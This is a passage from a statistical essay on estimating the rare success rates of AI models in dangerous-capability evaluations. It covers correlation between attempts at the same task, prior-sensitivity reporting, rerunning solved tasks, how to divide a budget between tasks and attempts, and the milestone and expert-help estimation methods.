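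The conflict of interest remains despite this openness. A developer may want to show that its model is safe enough to release, and in the two-value example the prior weight on ρ = 0.9 determines the result. The table still uses the uniform prior on p.

| Prior weight on ρ = 0.9 | Posterior weight after 200 failures | 95% bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 2.6% |
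| 10% | 37% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 84% | 10.1% |
| 90% | 98% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 10.7% |

A developer who gives strong correlation a 1% prior probability can report an upper bound of 2.6% on the success rate, while one who gives it 10% must report 7.3%. Both may be sincere, and we can't tell from the failures which is right. The lower weight is riskier. If ρ is really 0.9 and the success rate is 5%, 27% of evaluations will have 200 failures, and in those cases every developer who used the 1% weight will report a bound that is too low.

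Some statisticians avoid the problem by not using priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package called evalstats, uses a frequentist approach, though it acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. After 200 failures, an evaluator who states no prior must either accept the 13.9% bound or make a similar assumption without calling it a prior.

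A sensitivity report shows readers which prior was chosen and how much the conclusion depends on it. Before the run, the evaluator fixes her main prior, ideally with someone who has no stake in the outcome. She also converts it to a distribution of ρ at the success rates she cares about, because a default prior on the logit scale can imply a strong belief about ρ without making it obvious. After the run, she reports the bound before and after updating on the data, as in the first table of this section, so that readers can see how much the failures contributed. She then varies the prior weight on high correlations and reports the tipping point, the weight at which the claim stops holding. In the two-value example, the tipping point for the claim "below 5%" is a weight of about 4% on ρ = 0.9.

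A reviewer who puts the chance of strong correlation at 10% can see that the claim does not hold under that prior. Analysts should report the 13.9% bound beside the main result for readers who reject all the priors presented.

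## Which extra data would make the correlation estimable?

When successes are rare, ρ is nearly equal to the probability that a second attempt at a task succeeds given that the first did. An evaluator can measure this probability directly by going back to each task with a successful attempt and running it many more times.

### Rerunning the tasks that succeeded

Suppose the model had x_i successes in its n original attempts at task i. The evaluator makes m fresh attempts at every task with at least one success, and y_i of them succeed. She then averages the rerun success rates, weighting each task by its number of original successes:

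R = Σ x_i(y_i/m) / Σ x_i

For a task with success probability p_i, the expected value of x_i is np_i and the expected rerun rate is p_i. The reruns are fresh attempts, so the expected product is np_i². (Tasks without a success contribute zero to both sums, so she doesn't need to rerun them.) Averaged over many tasks, the numerator approaches nE[p_i²] and the denominator approaches np, which gives

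R → E[p_i²]/p = p + ρ(1 − p)

Solving for ρ gives the estimate (R − p̂)/(1 − p̂), where p̂ comes from the original attempts only. This is the Fleiss–Cuzick formula with R in place of r.

The weights can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the model solves some tasks 90% of the time, an equal number 5% of the time, and the rest never. The repeat-success probability is 86%, because most successes come from the easiest tasks. Ten attempts per task will almost always produce a success on the easiest tasks, and will also produce one on 40% of the tasks the model solves 5% of the time. A plain average over the solved tasks would give that second group too much weight and come out at 66%.

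The original attempts also contain some information about repeats. If she reruns every solved task the same number of times, she can replace y_i/m with (x_i − 1 + y_i)/(n − 1 + m), the success rate over all attempts at the task except the first success. She has to exclude that success because it is the reason she chose the task. She should also fix m in advance. If she stopped at the next success, the rerun rate would be too high on average.

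### One success and fifty reruns

In the running example, suppose one of the 200 attempts succeeds and the evaluator reruns that task 50 times. If all 50 reruns fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound on that task's success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. If 15 reruns succeed, the rate is probably near 30%, with a 95% interval from 18% to 45%.

The reruns say much less about ρ, because they concern a single task. After one success in ten attempts, the beta-binomial model ruled out only values of ρ above 0.95. We can extend that calculation to the reruns. With β = (1 − ρ)/ρ, a solved task has exactly one success in its first ten attempts and none in the next 50 with probability

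10 / [(β + 59) × (1/β + 1/(β + 1) + … + 1/(β + 9))]

This probability is 5% at ρ = 0.56, so 50 failed reruns lower the upper limit on ρ from 0.95 to 0.56. That is a useful gain, but the remaining range is still wide.

The other result is less informative. If she reran the task until she knew that its success rate was exactly 30%, the 90% interval for ρ under the same statistical model would still run from 0.14 to 0.97. Populations with a high ρ and populations with a fairly low ρ both contain some tasks that the AI model solves 30% of the time. She needs other solved tasks to tell them apart.

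The estimate of p must also exclude the reruns. If 15 of the reruns succeeded, pooling all 250 attempts would give a success rate of 6.4% instead of 0.5%, because a fifth of the attempts would be reruns of a task chosen for its success. Updating each solved task's score and then averaging over tasks would make the estimate too low. If every task had a success rate of 5%, the tasks with no success in ten attempts would keep a score of zero, and with 50 reruns of each solved task the average would be about 2.5%.

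Before starting the reruns, she should check that the original success was real. If the grader passed a failed attempt by mistake, the reruns will probably all fail and make ρ look low.

### How many solved tasks are enough?

The precision of R depends mostly on how many different tasks the model has solved. Consider a design in which the evaluator tries each task once and then reruns every success m times. In the beta-binomial model with rare successes, the variance of R is approximately

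[ρ(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)] × (ρ + 1/m) / S

where S is the number of solved tasks. The ρ inside the second bracket comes from differences between solved tasks, and the 1/m comes from the limited number of reruns. If ρ = 0.3 and S = 5, the standard error is 0.114 with ten reruns per task, 0.102 with fifty and 0.098 with an unlimited number. After the first ten or so, further reruns add little.

To find S solved tasks, she needs about S/p first attempts. Minimising the variance for a fixed total number of attempts gives a simple rule for the number of reruns:

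m = 1/√(ρp)

At p = 1%, this is 18 reruns if ρ = 0.3 and 14 if ρ = 0.5. She doesn't know p or ρ beforehand, but the result is not very sensitive to m, so anything between 10 and 30 reruns is reasonable.

If the success rate p is 1% and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.3, estimating ρ with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 23 solved tasks. That means attempting 2,300 different tasks once each, then rerunning the solved ones about 400 times in total. Making ten attempts at every task instead would take roughly 1,400 tasks and 14,000 attempts to reach the same precision. Rerunning only the successes cuts the number of attempts by a factor of five, but it uses more tasks, and few dangerous-capability evaluations have even 230.

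### New tasks or more attempts at the same ones?

If all 200 attempts fail, there is nothing to rerun, and the evaluator has to decide where to make her next attempts. The table shows the upper bound on p if she makes 200 more and they all fail too.

| Use of the 200 extra attempts | No assumption about ρ | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.3 | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None made | 13.9% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
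| Ten more at each of the 20 tasks | 13.9% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Ten at each of 20 new tasks | 7.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| One at each of 200 new tasks | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

With 200 new tasks, the bound barely depends on ρ, so an evaluator who can get that many doesn't need to know ρ to make a claim about p. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), which applies the ICC to AI agents, also finds that running more tasks with fewer trials each gives the lowest variance.

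New tasks are also the best way to find successes to rerun. If p = 1% and ρ = 0.3, ten more attempts at each old task would add 0.3 solved tasks on average. Twenty new tasks with ten attempts each would add 0.8, and 200 new tasks with one attempt each would add two. The evaluator can't learn anything about ρ from single attempts alone, so they should plan the reruns from the start and keep some budget for them.

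All three ways of allocating the attempts give the same upper bound on the chance that a persistent user solves a task at least once in 100 attempts, because the worst case is ρ = 0, where only the total number of attempts matters. That bound is 53% after 400 failures, down from 78% after 200.

New tasks cost money to write and check, which can justify several attempts at each. If the aim is to minimise the variance of the observed success rate for a fixed budget, the best number of attempts per task is

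√[(cost of a new task / cost of an attempt) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a task costs as much as 100 attempts, the formula gives 30 attempts per task at ρ = 0.1, ten at ρ = 0.5 and three at ρ = 0.9. The running example's ten attempts per task are therefore sensible for an evaluator who expects ρ to be about 0.5 and finds tasks expensive. But the formula requires a value for ρ, which she is trying to estimate. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), which studies how to divide a budget when testing AI agents that search for information, traces such cost-based rules to research on search engines. It also cites evidence that predictions about other designs are sensitive to the sample used to make them.

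Some evaluators only want the score on a fixed benchmark. For this, *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) builds a confidence interval from how often attempts at the same task disagree. On recorded results from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, one of its designs gave a narrower average interval than uniform sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. But the intervals don't apply to tasks outside the benchmark, and a set of 200 failures has no disagreements to count.

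### Sampling that favours the hardest problems

Reruns concentrate on tasks the model can solve. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) propose almost the opposite. They do so because they want to forecast pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for values of k far larger than the number of attempts they can run per problem.

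They fit a beta-binomial model by maximum likelihood to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, which works even if some problems get more attempts than others. Among the problems with the fewest successes so far, they give the next attempt to the one with the fewest attempts, breaking ties at random.

To justify this rule, they work out the allocation that would minimise the variance of a simple pass@k estimator if the true success rates were known. The best number of attempts at a problem is proportional to

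√[p_i(1 − p_i)^(2k − 1)]

This is largest at p_i = 1/(2k). For a forecast of 1,000 attempts, the most useful problems are those the model solves about once in 2,000 attempts, and a problem it solves 30% of the time should get almost none of the budget. That makes sense for pass@k, since 1,000 attempts will solve the easier problem anyway. But successes on these easier problems determine the repeat-success probability, and therefore ρ.

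In the running example, the rule would never return to a solved task until each of the other 19 had also succeeded. If a task succeeded on its third attempt, the evaluator would know only that. This is some evidence about ρ, because in the beta-binomial model a task solved within ten attempts succeeds on the first one 77% of the time if ρ = 0.9, but only 14% if ρ = 0.1. She would learn much more from rerunning the solved task 50 times. If all 200 attempts fail, the rule spreads them evenly across the tasks, as she would have done anyway.

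Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on recorded data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from CodeContests, MATH and AdvBench, a set of prompts for testing whether attackers can get harmful output from a model. They gave each method a small sample of these attempts and compared its forecasts, for k between 10 and 1,000, with the success rates in the full data.

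They compared the new method with two earlier ones. One fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k, and its forecasts often exceeded 100%. The other sorts the observed success rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution, and it consistently underestimated pass@k for large k. The new method came closest to the full data across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'.

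Most of this gain probably comes from the fitting method. Kazdan and colleagues say the benefit of the sampling rule is hard to isolate on their real datasets. In one simulation with 64 problems and 256 attempts, the rule cut the mean squared error of the beta-binomial forecast from 0.000017 to 0.000006. With uniform sampling, the binned method had an error of 0.03, more than a thousand times higher. The simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, so this test favoured the beta-binomial model.

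They also report that the rule has little or no advantage when most problems are hard, because few problems are solved early enough to free up attempts for the rest. Most evaluations of dangerous capabilities are like this. The forecasts also depend on the beta shape, so the limits on extrapolation that Singh and Singh describe apply to them.

They show that the sampling rule can be ignored in the likelihood, since it depends only on results already seen. An evaluator who reruns her successes can therefore estimate ρ by fitting a beta-binomial model to all her attempts, without the bias that affects simple averages. Suppose one task is solved once in ten attempts and 15 times in 50 reruns, while 19 other tasks are never solved in ten attempts each. The fit then gives ρ of about 0.35 and p of about 1.3%. This estimate of p is higher than the observed 0.5% because the reruns suggest that the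 original one success in ten was unlucky. It depends on the assumed beta shape, so she should still report p̂ from the original attempts.

### Milestones and expert help

If a model never finishes a task, its partial progress may still be informative. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced two ways to estimate very low success rates from such progress.

The milestone method splits a task into sequential steps. The evaluator runs the agent several times from a prepared state at the start of each step, estimates the success rate for that step, and multiplies the rates. The result is much less noisy than an estimate from full runs. Suppose a task has three steps, each with a 20% success rate, so the agent completes the whole task 0.8% of the time. In 100 full runs, there is a 45% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 runs per step, each step would have about 20 successes,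 and the variance of the estimate would be about a tenth as large.

Multiplying success rates across milestones also makes failures look like much stronger evidence of a low success rate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues revisit the "Implement paper" task from Phuong and colleagues, in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at all four milestones. Phuong and colleagues reported a 97.5% upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one trial, whereas forty failed runs of the whole task would give a bound of about 9%. The lower bound assumes that success rates multiply, which is wrong if one hidden cause affects several milestones. Milestones also help estimate ρ only if the agent passes some of them, so forty failed milestones are no better for this purpose than forty failed runs of the whole task.

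At each step, the model proposes several next actions, ranked by how likely it was to produce them, and a human expert picks the first one that would make progress. Picking number i on the list multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This halves the estimate even when the top-ranked action is a good one, so ten trivial steps would reduce it to less than one in 1,000.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could solve at least occasionally. Each task was run 100 times from start to finish and sampled 100 times at each milestone. When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the actual success rate fell outside the 97.5%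 interval for seven of the ten, and every estimate was too low. Agents often reached the right answer by a route that skipped or reordered the milestones.

The table shows four of their ten tasks. Its last row gives the ρ that each set of success rates implies if we treat all ten tasks as a sample from a population.

| Task | Actual success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
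| Modify and rerun a script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58% | 44% | 3% |
| ρ across all ten tasks | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Ten tasks and a mixture of two models can't establish a general pattern, but both methods made the tasks look more alike than they were. With expert help, the doubling task got an estimate of 0.4%, about what eight halvings would give, even though the model nearly always solved it. An evaluator who took ρ from these estimates would treat her attempts as nearly independent and report an upper bound on p that was far too low.

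The milestone estimates had their largest relative error on the hardest task, where the estimate was 0.1% and the actual value was 3%. Evaluators would most want such a method for tasks like this. Højmark and colleagues suggest looking for better estimators in the wider literature on simulating rare events.

### Does correlation in the steps carry over to full success?

Agents pass intermediate steps more often than they complete whole tasks, so an evaluator can usually estimate ρ for a milestone, such as gaining access to a machine. Whether that estimate is informative about ρ for full success depends on which step makes success rare.

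Suppose the model always passes the first milestone on half of the tasks and never passes it on the rest, so ρ for that milestone is 1. After passing the milestone, it completes any of these tasks 2% of the time. The overall success rate is then 1%, the repeat-success probability is 2%, and ρ for full success is only 0.01.

Now suppose it passes the first milestone half the time on every task, so ρ for the milestone is 0. From there, it always completes the same 2% of tasks and never completes the others. The overall success rate is again 1%, but once it has solved a task, it will solve it again half the time, and ρ for full success is 0.49. In both cases, the milestone's ρ is a bad estimate of ρ for full success.

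The milestone is a good guide if the remaining steps are about equally hard on every task. If the model completes the remainder with the same probability c wherever it passes the milestone, then p_i is c times the milestone's success probability, and

repeat-success probability for the task = c × repeat-success probability for the milestone

If c is close to 1, reaching the milestone is the main obstacle, and the milestone's ρ applies to success almost unchanged. If c is small and the same for every task, success depends mostly on luck in the later steps, as in the constant-CV case for borrowing ρ from easier tasks.

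The evaluator can test this assumption by starting the model just after the milestone on each of her 20 tasks and comparing how often it finishes each one. If it finishes a few tasks reliably and never finishes the others, as in the second example, the milestone's ρ is no use, and these completion rates are better evidence about ρ for full success. They have the same weakness as the milestone method, because the model might not reach the prepared state by itself, or might succeed by another route. If the model never finishes from any prepared state, c could be zero for every task or close to 1 for a few tasks she didn't sample, and ρ remains as uncertain as after the 200 failures.
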